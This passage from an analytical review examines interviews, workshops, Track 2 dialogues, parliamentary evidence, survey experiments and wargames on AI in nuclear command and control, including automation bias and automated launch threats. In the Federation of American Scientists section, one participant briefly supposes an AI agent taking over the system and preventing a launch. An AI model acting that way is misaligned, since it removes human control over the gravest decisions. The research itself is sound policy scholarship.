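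### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's 32 interviews

The largest recent set of interviews comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) was built around six questions. It examined how AI and other new technologies together could raise the risk of nuclear use, how they could help prevent it, and in what ways they made it more or less likely. It also examined how far the people responsible were considering these effects, what deserved more attention, and what investments and rules were needed.

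The interviewees included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and James Winnefeld, a former vice chairman. Both posts involve advising a president. Lord Browne of Ladyton had been Britain's defence secretary, and Jill Hruby had run the agency that maintains American warheads. Nina Wagner was listed as a Pentagon official for nuclear policy. Most of the others were academics, think-tank researchers and technologists, and one was the writer Cory Doctorow.

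Several interviewees feared that an enemy could mislead the president about what was happening. It might fake a message from a trusted adviser, corrupt sensor data, or spread doubt about whether American forces were loyal and ready. The president could then make "good decisions based on bad information". One interviewee said a country's own language models might add to the problem, because they can instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and a president might take the polish as a sign that staff had already weighed the contents. This account of automation bias is more specific than a survey ranking can be, and researchers could test it by showing officials the same briefing with different information about who wrote it.

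Interviewees also worried that an enemy could target the people who run the nuclear forces. Phones and other devices leave a trail of data, which Shaw and colleagues call "digital exhaust". An enemy could use it to identify missile crews and their families, then harass, deceive or distract large numbers of them at once. One interviewee imagined attacks, prepared over years, that would disable 10% or more of a country's ability to retaliate. A pledge to keep humans in the loop would not prevent such attacks, because they would be aimed at those humans.

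Many of the same people also saw benefits, and often mentioned that AI could make warnings more reliable by combining data from more sensors. One urged great care with the artificial data that engineers would need for training. Shaw and colleagues suggest having several distinct models vote on whether an attack is under way. As with a second warning system, this would help only if the models' errors were independent. Shaw and colleagues also suggest using AI to study whom a rival's leaders talk to. One interviewee said the pandemic had made Russian nuclear decision making hard to follow because Vladimir Putin "didn't talk to anyone".

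Shaw and colleagues concluded that neither governments nor companies were working towards a comprehensive understanding of how commercial technology was changing nuclear security. Vaddi similarly recalled colleagues being occupied with other problems.

The study attributes most of these views to "several" or "multiple" interviewees, so it is hard to tell how widely they were held, and a reader cannot know whether a point came from Mullen or Doctorow. Shaw and colleagues say they describe a range of responses, not a consensus.

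The emphasis on corrupted information was not entirely spontaneous either. The study grew out of conversations in NTI's advisory group, whose members already suspected that keeping a human in the loop would not be enough. Two of the interviewees, Browne and Ernest Moniz, helped lead NTI, and a third, the investor Ray Rothrock, helped pay for the study.

### Specialists in the same room

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop in February 2025 were more sceptical about what AI is for. They pointed out that a change in doctrine or organisation might give a president as much extra time as faster analysis would, with less risk, and they knew of no official American method for comparing the options. Some with government experience expected adoption to be slow because nobody wanted to take risks with NC3. One participant also raised the possibility that an AI agent could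 take over the system and prevent a launch, which few questionnaires would cover.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a second meeting, which the organisation held a year later with more than 60 people. One panellist challenged the assumption that speed is desirable, because diplomacy between people is slow and the delay can give both sides a chance to step back. Participants also thought that policymakers knew too little about current models to write precise rules, and that AI developers knew too little about nuclear operations to predict how their models would behave in a crisis.

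The two groups seem to have judged the use of AI in early warning differently. In 2025 participants counted it among the low-stakes uses, but they were thinking of rule-based programs that merge data. Participants in 2026 thought that using AI to combine data from warning sites might make an accidental error more likely. Specialists may have become more worried, but the second group was also larger and may have been thinking of newer kinds of AI.

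Confusion about the term "AI" was already a problem in 2023, when the European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former and serving officials, compared views in the five recognised nuclear powers. The network commissioned non-governmental experts to review the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature, and did its own research on the United States (Saltini 2023, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*). It discussed the reviews at one workshop, then brought experts from all five countries to another. Participants remarked on how unsure the arms control community was about what AI is.

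The reviews help to interpret some gaps in official statements. French officials rarely discussed AI in nuclear forces, partly because they thought the technology was immature and partly because, in France's conservative debate about deterrence, raising the subject could look like a departure from doctrine. Chinese official documents did not specify what role AI should have in nuclear weapons, but scholars, policy experts and some military officers informally agreed that it would not replace people in strategic decisions. Xi Jinping endorsed human control a year later in Lima, so in this case the experts' view was a good guide to the government's. Saltini found very little open Russian discussion of AI in nuclear command.

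At the second workshop, participants also discussed two imagined crises in which they believed an adversary had added AI to its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. Many preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis. They tended to trust the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants seemed more willing to trust it in general. This would support the view of some participants at the 2025 Washington workshop that older leaders would trust AI less than their staff. But Saltini presents these as observations from a discussion, without measurements, and the participants were not leaders.

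### Talking to Chinese and Russian experts

Experts and former officials from rival states also meet in unofficial talks known as Track 2 dialogues. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since October 2019. According to Brookings (2025), the two teams soon found they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. They also found that both sides wanted humans to control nuclear launch decisions.

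Joe Biden and Xi endorsed that principle three months after the glossary appeared. The dialogue may have made it easier for China to agree, but American diplomats were pressing for the same commitment through official channels, so the timing does not show that the experts caused the agreement. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) makes the more modest claim that such talks let experts explore a subject before their governments have fully developed a position. Even sincere statements by a Chinese participant at that stage may not predict what Beijing will decide.

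Some participants publish under their own names. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue, wants other nuclear powers to join the understanding on human control and wants more detailed rules for applying it. According to the newsletter aisafetychina, he considers a total ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic. McGuire, a former American official, holds almost the same views, so the two may be closer to each other than either is to campaigners for a complete ban.

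The discussions usually stay private. Before American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, spoke to a reporter on condition that the article not be published until the meeting was over. His side wanted the delay to "protect the process" (DefenseScoop, 2024). The article does report that when Shanahan joined the talks in about 2020, the two sides were drafting shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons.

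Officials sometimes learn more about closed-door meetings than the public does. The American delegation to a July 2025 dialogue in China on strategic stability briefed two State Department offices afterwards, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026). NTI (2026) reports that participants in another 2025 meeting, on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, wanted to add emerging technologies to the agenda and hoped to move to "Track 1.5", in which serving officials join the experts. Including officials would bring the talks closer to the people who decide, but those officials might feel obliged to defend their governments' positions.

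There is much less evidence for Russia. Stepanova's *U.S.-Russia Military to Military Dialogue* (2022) records four online discussions between retired senior American and Russian officers in 2020 and 2021, which covered emerging technologies among other subjects. The officers are unusually relevant because they had served in the forces they were discussing, but they met before language models became widely known. A later note in the paper says that most of the activities meant to reduce tension stopped after the war in Ukraine began. Some contact continued, and Russia Matters' *Scenarios for the Future of US-Russia Strategic Stability and Arms Control* (2025) summarises a newer dialogue in which experts from both countries considered how relations might develop over the next five to ten years.

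### On the record in Parliament

Unlike closed-door meetings, parliamentary hearings let anyone check who said what, but the witnesses know they are speaking in public. In June 2023 a House of Lords committee questioned James Johnson, a lecturer at the University of Aberdeen, and Christopher King, a United Nations disarmament official, about AI and nuclear weapons. Neither takes part in British nuclear decisions. Some committee members had been close to such decisions, including Lord Browne and Lord Houghton, a former chief of the defence staff, but they were there to ask questions, not to give evidence.

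In the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Johnson said that rivalry between nuclear powers made it "very difficult to speak candidly" about AI, especially in classified NC3 systems. He was more forthcoming about the American bill to ban nuclear launches by autonomous AI. He accepted the main arguments for it but was persuaded by one objection, that if the United States gave up the option in advance, Russia and China would have less reason to negotiate about giving it up themselves. An official who opposed the bill for that reason might be as worried about automated launch as the bill's sponsors.

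### The same people in different rooms

Many of these sources agree that the launch decision should stay with people and that bad information is a serious danger. They may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of meetings suggests, because the same people and funders keep appearing. Browne questioned witnesses in the House of Lords, helped to lead NTI and was one of its interviewees. Mullen, another interviewee, also went to Beijing for a dialogue on strategic security. CUSEF, one of the sponsors of the talks, lists him alongside a former commander of US Strategic Command. The Future of Life Institute paid for both Washington workshops and for the Institute for Security and Technology's survey.

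Whoever writes the summary also has a good deal of influence. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the 2026 meeting includes a passage on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which it acknowledges participants did not discuss. Its policy recommendations combine the discussion with the staff's own analysis, so readers cannot always tell the two apart.

Serving officials who do attend are rarely free to depart from policy. Former officials are freer, but their knowledge of classified systems gets more out of date every year, and some still work for institutions that depend on government money.

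### What earlier leaders believed in private

Historians can sometimes check what a leader said against what he believed. On 23 September 1949 Harry Truman announced that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. American aircraft had collected radioactive particles from it. Yet Truman appears to have doubted well after 1949 that the Soviets had the bomb, as Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment notes in a background paper for the 2026 workshop, citing research by Alex Wellerstein. Truman told a reporter about his doubts in January 1953, a few days after leaving office.

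The president's announcement had referred to an explosion, not a bomb, which left room for his doubt. But anyone who took it as a statement of his beliefs would have misjudged what he thought of his main rival's most important technology. A leader today could likewise warn in public about a rival's nuclear AI while privately doubting that it works, or the reverse.

Recollections can reveal a similar gap, though less reliably. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed they had accepted his advice. NATO's declared strategy at the time depended on the threat to use them first. McNamara was arguing against first use in the article, so he had a reason to remember the conversations as he did. A tape or note from the time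 would be stronger evidence, because nobody could have shaped it to fit a later argument.

There is no such archive for AI yet. The American government generally keeps classified records closed for at least 25 years, so historians may have to wait until the late 2040s to find out whether McGuire or Vaddi remembers the 2022 pledge correctly.

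## Experiments on legislators, officials and the public

An interviewer can ask officials why they distrust a machine, but officials may not know what would change their minds. A survey experiment can help find out. Researchers randomly give people different versions of the same scenario, so any difference in the average answers must come from either the version or chance. In the experiment closest to this subject, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament (MPs) and the British public to find out whether a nuclear threat works better when a computer would carry it out.

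### A Russian threat over Estonia

The scenario takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In the non-automated version, a person keeps control of the decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order to his armed forces. In the automated version, Putin also announces that Russia's AI systems will automatically launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. The agencies confirm that he has given this order too and that the system is on.

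Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO held back. They also said how strongly they would support or oppose Britain crossing the line with its allies. Schwartz and Horowitz had registered in advance their prediction that automation would raise both estimates and make respondents more willing to back down, because it would leave Putin less able to stop a launch.

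They ran the experiment three times. In September 2023 they recruited 800 British adults through Prolific, an online survey platform, and showed each person one of the two threats. In February 2024 they repeated it with about 1,060 people. This time they removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might let someone override the computer. In October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the revised wording to 117 MPs. Because there were so few MPs, each one read both threats, in random order.

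An earlier draft of the article gives more detail on the MPs' answers. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that respondents first read a vaguer warning in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. The table shows how answers to the automated and non-automated threats differed.

| Question | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
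| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first public study, 20% of those who read the automated threat strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other threat, but between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing it. Automation did not make people feel significantly more threatened by Russia or more eager to raise military spending, although Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted both. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat would already have pushed these answers close to their limits.

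The MPs' average estimate of the chance of nuclear war in this scenario was 39%, which is high, but real officials have feared similar odds. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a *New York Times* report that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

The MPs' views on accidents are the most direct evidence here of what legislators think about the risks of automation. On average they put the chance of an accidental launch at more than one in four, but thought a computer was hardly more likely to cause one than a system under human control. They were judging Russia's system, so their answers do not show that they would accept a similar one in Britain.

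### Why the MPs might have backed down

According to the theory, an automated threat makes people back down because they find it more believable. The MPs were less willing to cross the red line under the automated threat even though they did not find it more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Some may then have preferred the limited loss from backing down to a risk they could not judge. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving could be infinite.

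Pascal's argument does not by itself explain why the MPs treated the two threats differently. If any real chance of nuclear war were enough to make an MP back down, a 39% chance would be enough whoever controlled the weapons. For the explanation to work, the MPs must also dislike unknown odds. An MP might accept a 39% risk that seems familiar but avoid one that could be anything from 10% to 70%. This is plausible, because many people prefer known odds to unknown ones. But each MP gave a single percentage for each threat, which does not show how confident they were in it.

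Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that MPs might have found backing down easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine. Other evidence indicates that legislators pay attention to public opinion on nuclear weapons, but the two did not ask these MPs what they thought voters would say.

The MPs may also have expected an automated war to be worse. They estimated the chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon, not how many it would use. An MP who gave the same answer for both threats could still have believed that a computer would be less likely than Putin to stop after one explosion.

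The effect may also be small or due to chance. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is only about ten people. The p-value was about .02, so if automation had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time. But Schwartz and Horowitz tested three outcomes on the MPs, and a strict correction for three tests would require a p-value below about .017. The researchers recorded their predictions beforehand, so they cannot have chosen them to fit the answers, but only one of the three came true among the MPs.

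How much automation seems to matter also depends on how the answers are counted. On the full seven-point scale, replacing Putin's vague warning with an explicit, non-automated nuclear threat moved MPs' average answer 0.39 points towards opposing military action, and automating the threat moved it another 0.18 points. But when Schwartz and Horowitz counted only how many MPs supported crossing the red line, support fell by 13.3 percentage points between the vague warning and the automated threat, and about nine of those points came from automation. Automation therefore accounts for about a third of the total change on the first measure and two thirds on the second. A few MPs near the line between support and neutrality could account for the gap between the two measures.

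Reading both versions may also have affected the MPs. They could see that the computer was the main difference, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that such guesses rarely affect answers much. MPs who wanted to please the researchers would probably have raised their estimates of nuclear use, since that was the more obvious prediction.

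A wish to seem consistent could have had the opposite effect. An MP who had just answered 40% might have repeated the figure even if automation worried them, which would have hidden a real difference. But the MPs raised their average estimate from 34.3% to 38.5% when the threat became explicit, so they did not all repeat their earlier answers. The softer wording cannot fully explain the MPs' answers either, because the public read the same wording in February 2024 and still found the automated threat more credible.

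Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may trust governments to test such a system properly before using it, which would explain the lack of a difference on accidents. The MPs may equally have had little faith in the Russian officers who would otherwise be in charge. Both explanations fit the answers, but only the first implies that the MPs had confidence in the machines.

### What certainty about the system does to the result

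The scenario tests a very strong form of the threat, because intelligence agencies confirm that the automated launch system is on. A real prime minister would be more likely to hear that Russia claimed to have such a system, that satellites had detected some unusual activity and that the agencies disagreed about what it meant.

Doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the effect. If MPs thought Putin was as likely to be bluffing as to have turned the system on, and treated a bluff about automation like an ordinary nuclear threat, the nine-point effect would shrink to about four or five points, which would be easy to miss in a sample of 117. Schwartz and Horowitz expect some leaders to hesitate despite such doubt, but leave the exact role of uncertainty to future research.

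The choice of Estonia also matters, because Britain has a treaty commitment to defend it and leads the NATO force there, which gave British respondents strong reasons to resist the threat. They also knew that Putin had made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. But Russia had already built Perimeter, a partly automated system, and its losses in Ukraine had shown how much it was willing to endure. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the scenario a fair test because it gave respondents reasons both for and against resisting. The result might still be quite different in a crisis over Taiwan or Kashmir.

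A few weeks after the MPs answered, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Russia's irresponsible nuclear rhetoric would not deter Britain from supporting Ukraine. Schwartz and Horowitz think their results contradict him, since explicit threats made MPs less willing to fight. That conclusion is too strong, because Starmer was talking about aid to Ukraine, while the MPs were considering direct attacks on Russian forces. Even after the automated threat, the MPs' average answer was 3.0 on the seven-point scale, closer to support than to opposition, so most of their support seems to have remained.

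### Reaching people closer to government

*Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether public opinion affects elite views on nuclear use. The respondents were 103 British parliamentarians, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. Each played the national security adviser to the president or prime minister, read three fictional intelligence memoranda and advised on whether to use nuclear weapons. Legislators rarely have to give such advice, and AI was not part of the scenarios.

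In the first scenario, Iran defies a public warning and attacks American or British bases with missiles and nerve agents, killing at least 4,700 troops and 6,100 civilians. The leader can retaliate with nuclear or conventional missiles. The nuclear option has a better chance of destroying Iran's chemical weapons but would do more damage to the surrounding area. Some respondents read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response, while others read that 81% opposed one.

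In another scenario, North Korea uses nuclear weapons against an American or British naval force and the South Korean port of Busan. In the last scenario, Pakistan drops four nuclear bombs on Indian forces in Kashmir, and respondents judge whether India's prime minister would want to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The table shows the share of respondents who thought each outcome likely, first when the public opposed nuclear use and then when the public supported it.

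| Outcome | US government employees | UK government employees | British parliamentarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would advise a nuclear strike on Iran | 34% → 57% | 26% → 42% | 19% → 35% |
| Their own leader would prefer a nuclear strike on Iran | 48% → 67% | 37% → 59% | 23% → 36% |
| India's leader would prefer nuclear retaliation | 61% → 82% | 58% → 83% | 64% → 77% |

A single poll result thus swayed many of these people on one of the gravest decisions a government can make. The evidence is strong for government employees in the Iran scenario but weaker for parliamentarians. The change in parliamentarians' own advice just missed statistical significance (p = .054), and the change in what they expected of the prime minister was well short of it (p = .377). Smetana and colleagues had only 103 participants, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

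Public opinion mattered less in the scenario where North Korea had used nuclear weapons. The poll changed respondents' own advice by only 9 to 11 points, and the effect was statistically significant only among British government employees. Respondents may have thought that military needs outweighed politics once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

The government employees also seemed to think that a foreign leader would be easier to sway than their own. Public support added 21 to 25 points to the share who expected India's leader to want nuclear retaliation, but only 6 to 8 points to the share who expected this of their own leader in response to North Korea. The two crises differ in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. But if people judge foreign leaders differently, an official might also expect a rival's leader to give in to a machine's recommendation and trust their own leader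 to question it.

The study's main value for research on nuclear AI is practical. Smetana and colleagues reached all these people in about four months. They surveyed parliamentarians through a regular Survation poll and recruited government employees through Prolific, the same platform that Schwartz and Horowitz used for the public. Even legislators were willing to answer detailed questions about using nuclear weapons, and about one in six of the 650 members of the House of Commons took part in the YouGov survey alone.

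Polling companies restrict how many questions researchers can put to MPs, so Schwartz and Horowitz had to drop several of theirs. The government employees held official policy roles, but those roles may not have involved nuclear weapons. Smetana and colleagues acknowledge that serving members of the executive and senior advisers are hard to sample, and describe their respondents as a compromise between seniority and sample size.

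### Can the public stand in for leaders?

Experiments on the public are cheaper and can be much larger, so it would help to know when their results also apply to leaders. The best general evidence that they do comes from the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared 162 pairs of experiments in which members of the public and elites faced the same choice. According to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary of his analysis, the effects did not differ in direction in over 98% of the pairs, or in size in almost 90%.

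These figures measure how much people's answers change when the scenario changes, not whether leaders and the public start from the same position. For example, the same piece of news could raise support for a nuclear strike by 10 percentage points in both groups, even if 20% of one group and 50% of the other supported it beforehand. A researcher could then study either group to estimate the effect of the news, but could not use the public's answers to estimate how many leaders would support a strike.

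The agreement may also look stronger than it is. Elite samples are usually small, which makes real differences hard to detect. If Kertzer counted two effects as the same whenever the difference between them was not statistically significant, some pairs may match only because the studies included too few elites.

Researchers have repeatedly found that elites and the public hold different views on nuclear weapons. Smetana and colleagues cite gaps in support for nuclear strikes between citizens and parliamentarians in Germany, found by Smetana and Onderco, and in Britain. They also describe evidence that elites strongly dislike using nuclear weapons even when a strike would have major military advantages. In work published in 2025, David Logan examines how knowledge and the issue's prominence in people's minds contribute to such gaps.

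Groups that start with different levels of support can also respond differently to the same scenario. If almost no legislator would consider a nuclear strike, a scenario designed to reduce support can't reduce it much. Schwartz and Horowitz recognise this problem, and it is one reason they tested MPs instead of relying on Kertzer's result.

In Schwartz and Horowitz's own data, the public seems to be a poor substitute for legislators on automated nuclear threats. Automation raised the first public sample's estimate of the risk of nuclear use by about 12 points and the MPs' by less than one. It raised that sample's estimate of the risk of an accident by about 13 points and the MPs' by about two. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better and believe in it more, though they note that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

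Members of the public read one of the two threats and MPs read both, so we can't draw a firm conclusion from comparing them. Researchers could test how much this difference in design matters by showing both threats to a sample of the public. If that sample's estimates barely changed from one threat to the other, the apparent gap between legislators and voters would largely disappear.

Until then, the public's answers are probably most useful as evidence of the political pressure on leaders. In the experiments that Smetana and colleagues cite, public support for military action raised support among Israeli legislators by 16 points, British parliamentarians by 19 and American officers by 15. Leaders may therefore take account of public fears about automated weapons even if they do not share them.

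### Who follows a machine's advice

How leaders and officers respond to a machine may also depend on how much they know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether such knowledge matters among about 9,000 adults in five nuclear-armed countries (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) and four others (Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden). The Russian and Chinese samples included only city residents.

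Participants took the aircraft test that West Point cadets later took, with the same kinds of advice from an AI system or a human analyst. They judged ten aircraft after five practice rounds with feedback. In some rounds they received no advice, which gave a baseline.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it. They expected people who knew a little to trust it too much, because they would feel they understood it without seeing its limits. They expected those who knew the most to be more balanced. They combined familiarity with AI, experience of it and factual knowledge into a single measure. The estimated chance that people would change their answer on the AI's advice was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

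Among extensively tested advisers, people followed a human most often, but when the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to follow the AI. People who had done well in practice were generally less likely to change their answers. Information about testing had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general, while those with more trust in AI were much more likely to follow a tested system. If officials are similar, a good test record may reassure mainly those who were already fairly comfortable with AI.

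The curve is an imperfect measure of automation bias because the basic measure counts changing a wrong answer on good advice, which is a proper use of the AI, the same as changing a right answer on bad advice. A separate analysis of people who had done badly during practice is more informative. When those with little AI background changed an answer on the AI's advice, the change was an improvement about half the time, compared with nearly 70% of the time for those with the most background.

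Relatively few respondents were at the expert end of the curve. Only 25 of 9,016 got full marks on the two knowledge questions, and three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a background measure where the highest score was 0.86. The shape of the curve is therefore less certain at that end, despite the large overall sample. Background explained only a small part of the variation in how often people changed their answers.

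If the curve also applies to senior officials, a short course on AI could do harm by giving them confidence before they understood its limits. Pranay Vaddi's admission that he could not keep up with AI specialists would then be reassuring, because he recognized the gaps in his knowledge. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time and did not train anyone, so their study cannot show that a person's trust rises and falls with learning. Many officials have also gained everyday experience with chatbots since the study, which may have moved them along the curve.

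Horowitz and Kahn considered ordinary people suitable for this test because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and they saw no reason why those personnel would perform differently. The West Point cadets' greater resistance to wrong AI advice casts doubt on this. The public may not be a good guide to how people with military training would perform, even on a simple visual task.

Nuclear warning differs even more from the aircraft test. The participants had just practised with feedback, while a warning officer may never see a real attack and so cannot learn from experience what one looks like. Participants also worked alone, whereas officers in a warning centre can question each other, but can also assume that someone else has checked. Horowitz and Kahn mention two accidents in 2003 in which failures in American Patriot missile systems' automated tracking and identification contributed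 to three deaths. In their account, established practice had favoured the automated settings, so the individuals at the controls were not solely at fault.

### Attitudes to military AI in nine countries

General feelings about AI may also shape which military uses people will accept. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people across China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States in January 2026. The survey did not include an experiment, so it can show which opinions go together but not whether one causes another.

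Respondents rated how appropriate they found six uses of military AI, none of which concerned nuclear weapons. Three did not directly involve killing: studying satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt communications. The other three were choosing possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and finding and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

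Support was lower for uses that involved killing, and it fell as the machine gained more control. Fully autonomous killing was the least popular use in all nine countries. People who morally rejected letting machines make life-and-death decisions objected mainly to fully autonomous killing, and were not much more opposed than others to military AI in general. A belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for military AI, followed by a hawkish view of military force.

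Jungherr and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that people who saw more risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some of these people may regard military AI as a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may especially want their own country to have it before an enemy does.

There are other possible explanations. The questions about risk covered unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, the manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. A person who thinks AI is very powerful might agree that it poses all of these risks and also expect it to work well in war. Some people also tend to choose high numbers on any scale, which would make answers to separate questions correlate.

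Support for military AI was also higher among people in Europe who distrusted Russia, and among people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States. A European government that feared Russia might therefore meet less public resistance if it expanded its use of military AI, even if the technology had not improved.

If leaders respond to public opinion on nuclear AI the way the people in Smetana's experiment responded to public opinion on nuclear strikes, they have a good political reason to promise that a machine will never launch a weapon by itself. They would face much less pressure to limit software that interprets satellite images or suggests options, because the public objects far less to those uses.

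## Crisis games played by people and by language models

Crisis games, also called wargames or tabletop exercises, imitate how a government decides on its response to a threat. A prime minister facing a real threat would hear officials disagree, argue with ministers and then choose, whereas the British MPs who read about Vladimir Putin's automated threat answered alone. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told the news site The Record that her games resemble a National Security Council "having those difficult conversations about what to do in a crisis".

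In her game about vulnerable nuclear command systems, few teams used nuclear weapons, but some were prepared to automate them. When language models played crisis games, their readiness to use nuclear weapons varied so much with the design of the test that we can infer little from it about how leaders would behave.

### How a game works

Organisers divide the players into teams and give each player a role, such as head of state or intelligence adviser. Each team reads a scenario, discusses it and decides what its country will do, which is called a move. The organisers can then describe what happens next and ask for another move. They record the decisions, and often the discussion and each player's explanation.

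A game can show whether an official who reports distrusting AI in a survey would speak up when the rest of the team believes an AI system's warning, or give in because only five minutes are left. Rautenbach (2025) argues in *Play to prevent* that players also behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do, because their choices have consequences within the game.

Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame, ended in an imagined nuclear exchange. According to Rautenbach, it shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. But nobody can tell from one game whether the scenario, the players or luck produced the result. In an experimental game, researchers run the same scenario many times and randomly vary one or two features, as they would in a survey experiment.

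### What 115 teams did with vulnerable nuclear forces

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on such a game, played by 580 people in 115 teams. The game was about hacking, not AI, but players could see automating their nuclear weapons as a sensible defence.

Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", a nuclear power evenly matched with its neighbour, "Other State". In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region, claims the region and mentions "the nuclear option". In the second, it invades and considers being the first to use nuclear weapons. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions, and their members then answered surveys individually. The two scenarios took about three hours, far longer than a president would have after a missile warning.

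Schneider and colleagues told some teams, chosen at random, that they could hack Other State's NC3 and cut off its ability to launch. They also told some teams that Other State could do the same to them. The table shows how the four groups differed.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Planned to hack enemy NC3, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
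| A hacking tool and a weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Only a hacking tool | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Only a weakness | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups without a tool combined | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30%, both groups without a tool combined | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% of teams, at most ten, did in the second. The gap between 21% and 11% is therefore only about three teams. The difference between teams with and without a hacking tool is better supported, because no team without one used nuclear weapons.

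Among players whose team had only a weakness in its NC3, 60% said after the first scenario that the weakness made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so after the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Many scholars had expected such a weakness to make leaders strike early, before they lost the ability to launch.

Schneider and colleagues blame the riskiest behaviour on overconfidence in the hacking tool. Teams that had it often planned to combine it with air or naval attacks on the enemy's nuclear weapons. But the organisers had told these teams that the tool had a "high probability of success", so their confidence came partly from their instructions. The teams without a tool are better evidence of overconfidence, because almost a third of them planned to use one with no information about whether it would work. An official who assumes that an untested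 AI system will work would be making a similar mistake.

The weakness in NC3 had a different and less obvious effect, leading many teams to give lower commanders launch authority in advance, or even to automate the launch. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to bring its command system "to an autonomous level". The teams hoped to discourage an attack and to preserve their ability to retaliate.

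In the 2026 survey of American practitioners, 89% said AI should not autonomously control NC3. The two results do not contradict each other, because the players were different people and a "dead hand" need not use AI. But people may well reject automation in principle and still accept it once they believe an enemy is about to disable their forces. A survey with questions only about the principle would not reveal this.

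The result also depends on an extreme scenario. Schneider and colleagues deliberately imagined a very powerful hacking tool, which they acknowledge is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised NC3 system with few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that a network's structure determines whether such an attack is feasible. Players who knew their system had many backups might see less reason to automate it.

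### Specialists facing AI

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes a tabletop exercise for the US State Department that dealt specifically with AI in NC3. Players had more confidence in decision support from people than from machines. The researchers left the size of the gap to later research and were unsure whether greater familiarity with AI would close it. The report came out about three months after the release of ChatGPT, so players' views may have changed since. The West Point cadets who took the aircraft test in 2025 followed human and AI advisers about equally, though their task was much simpler.

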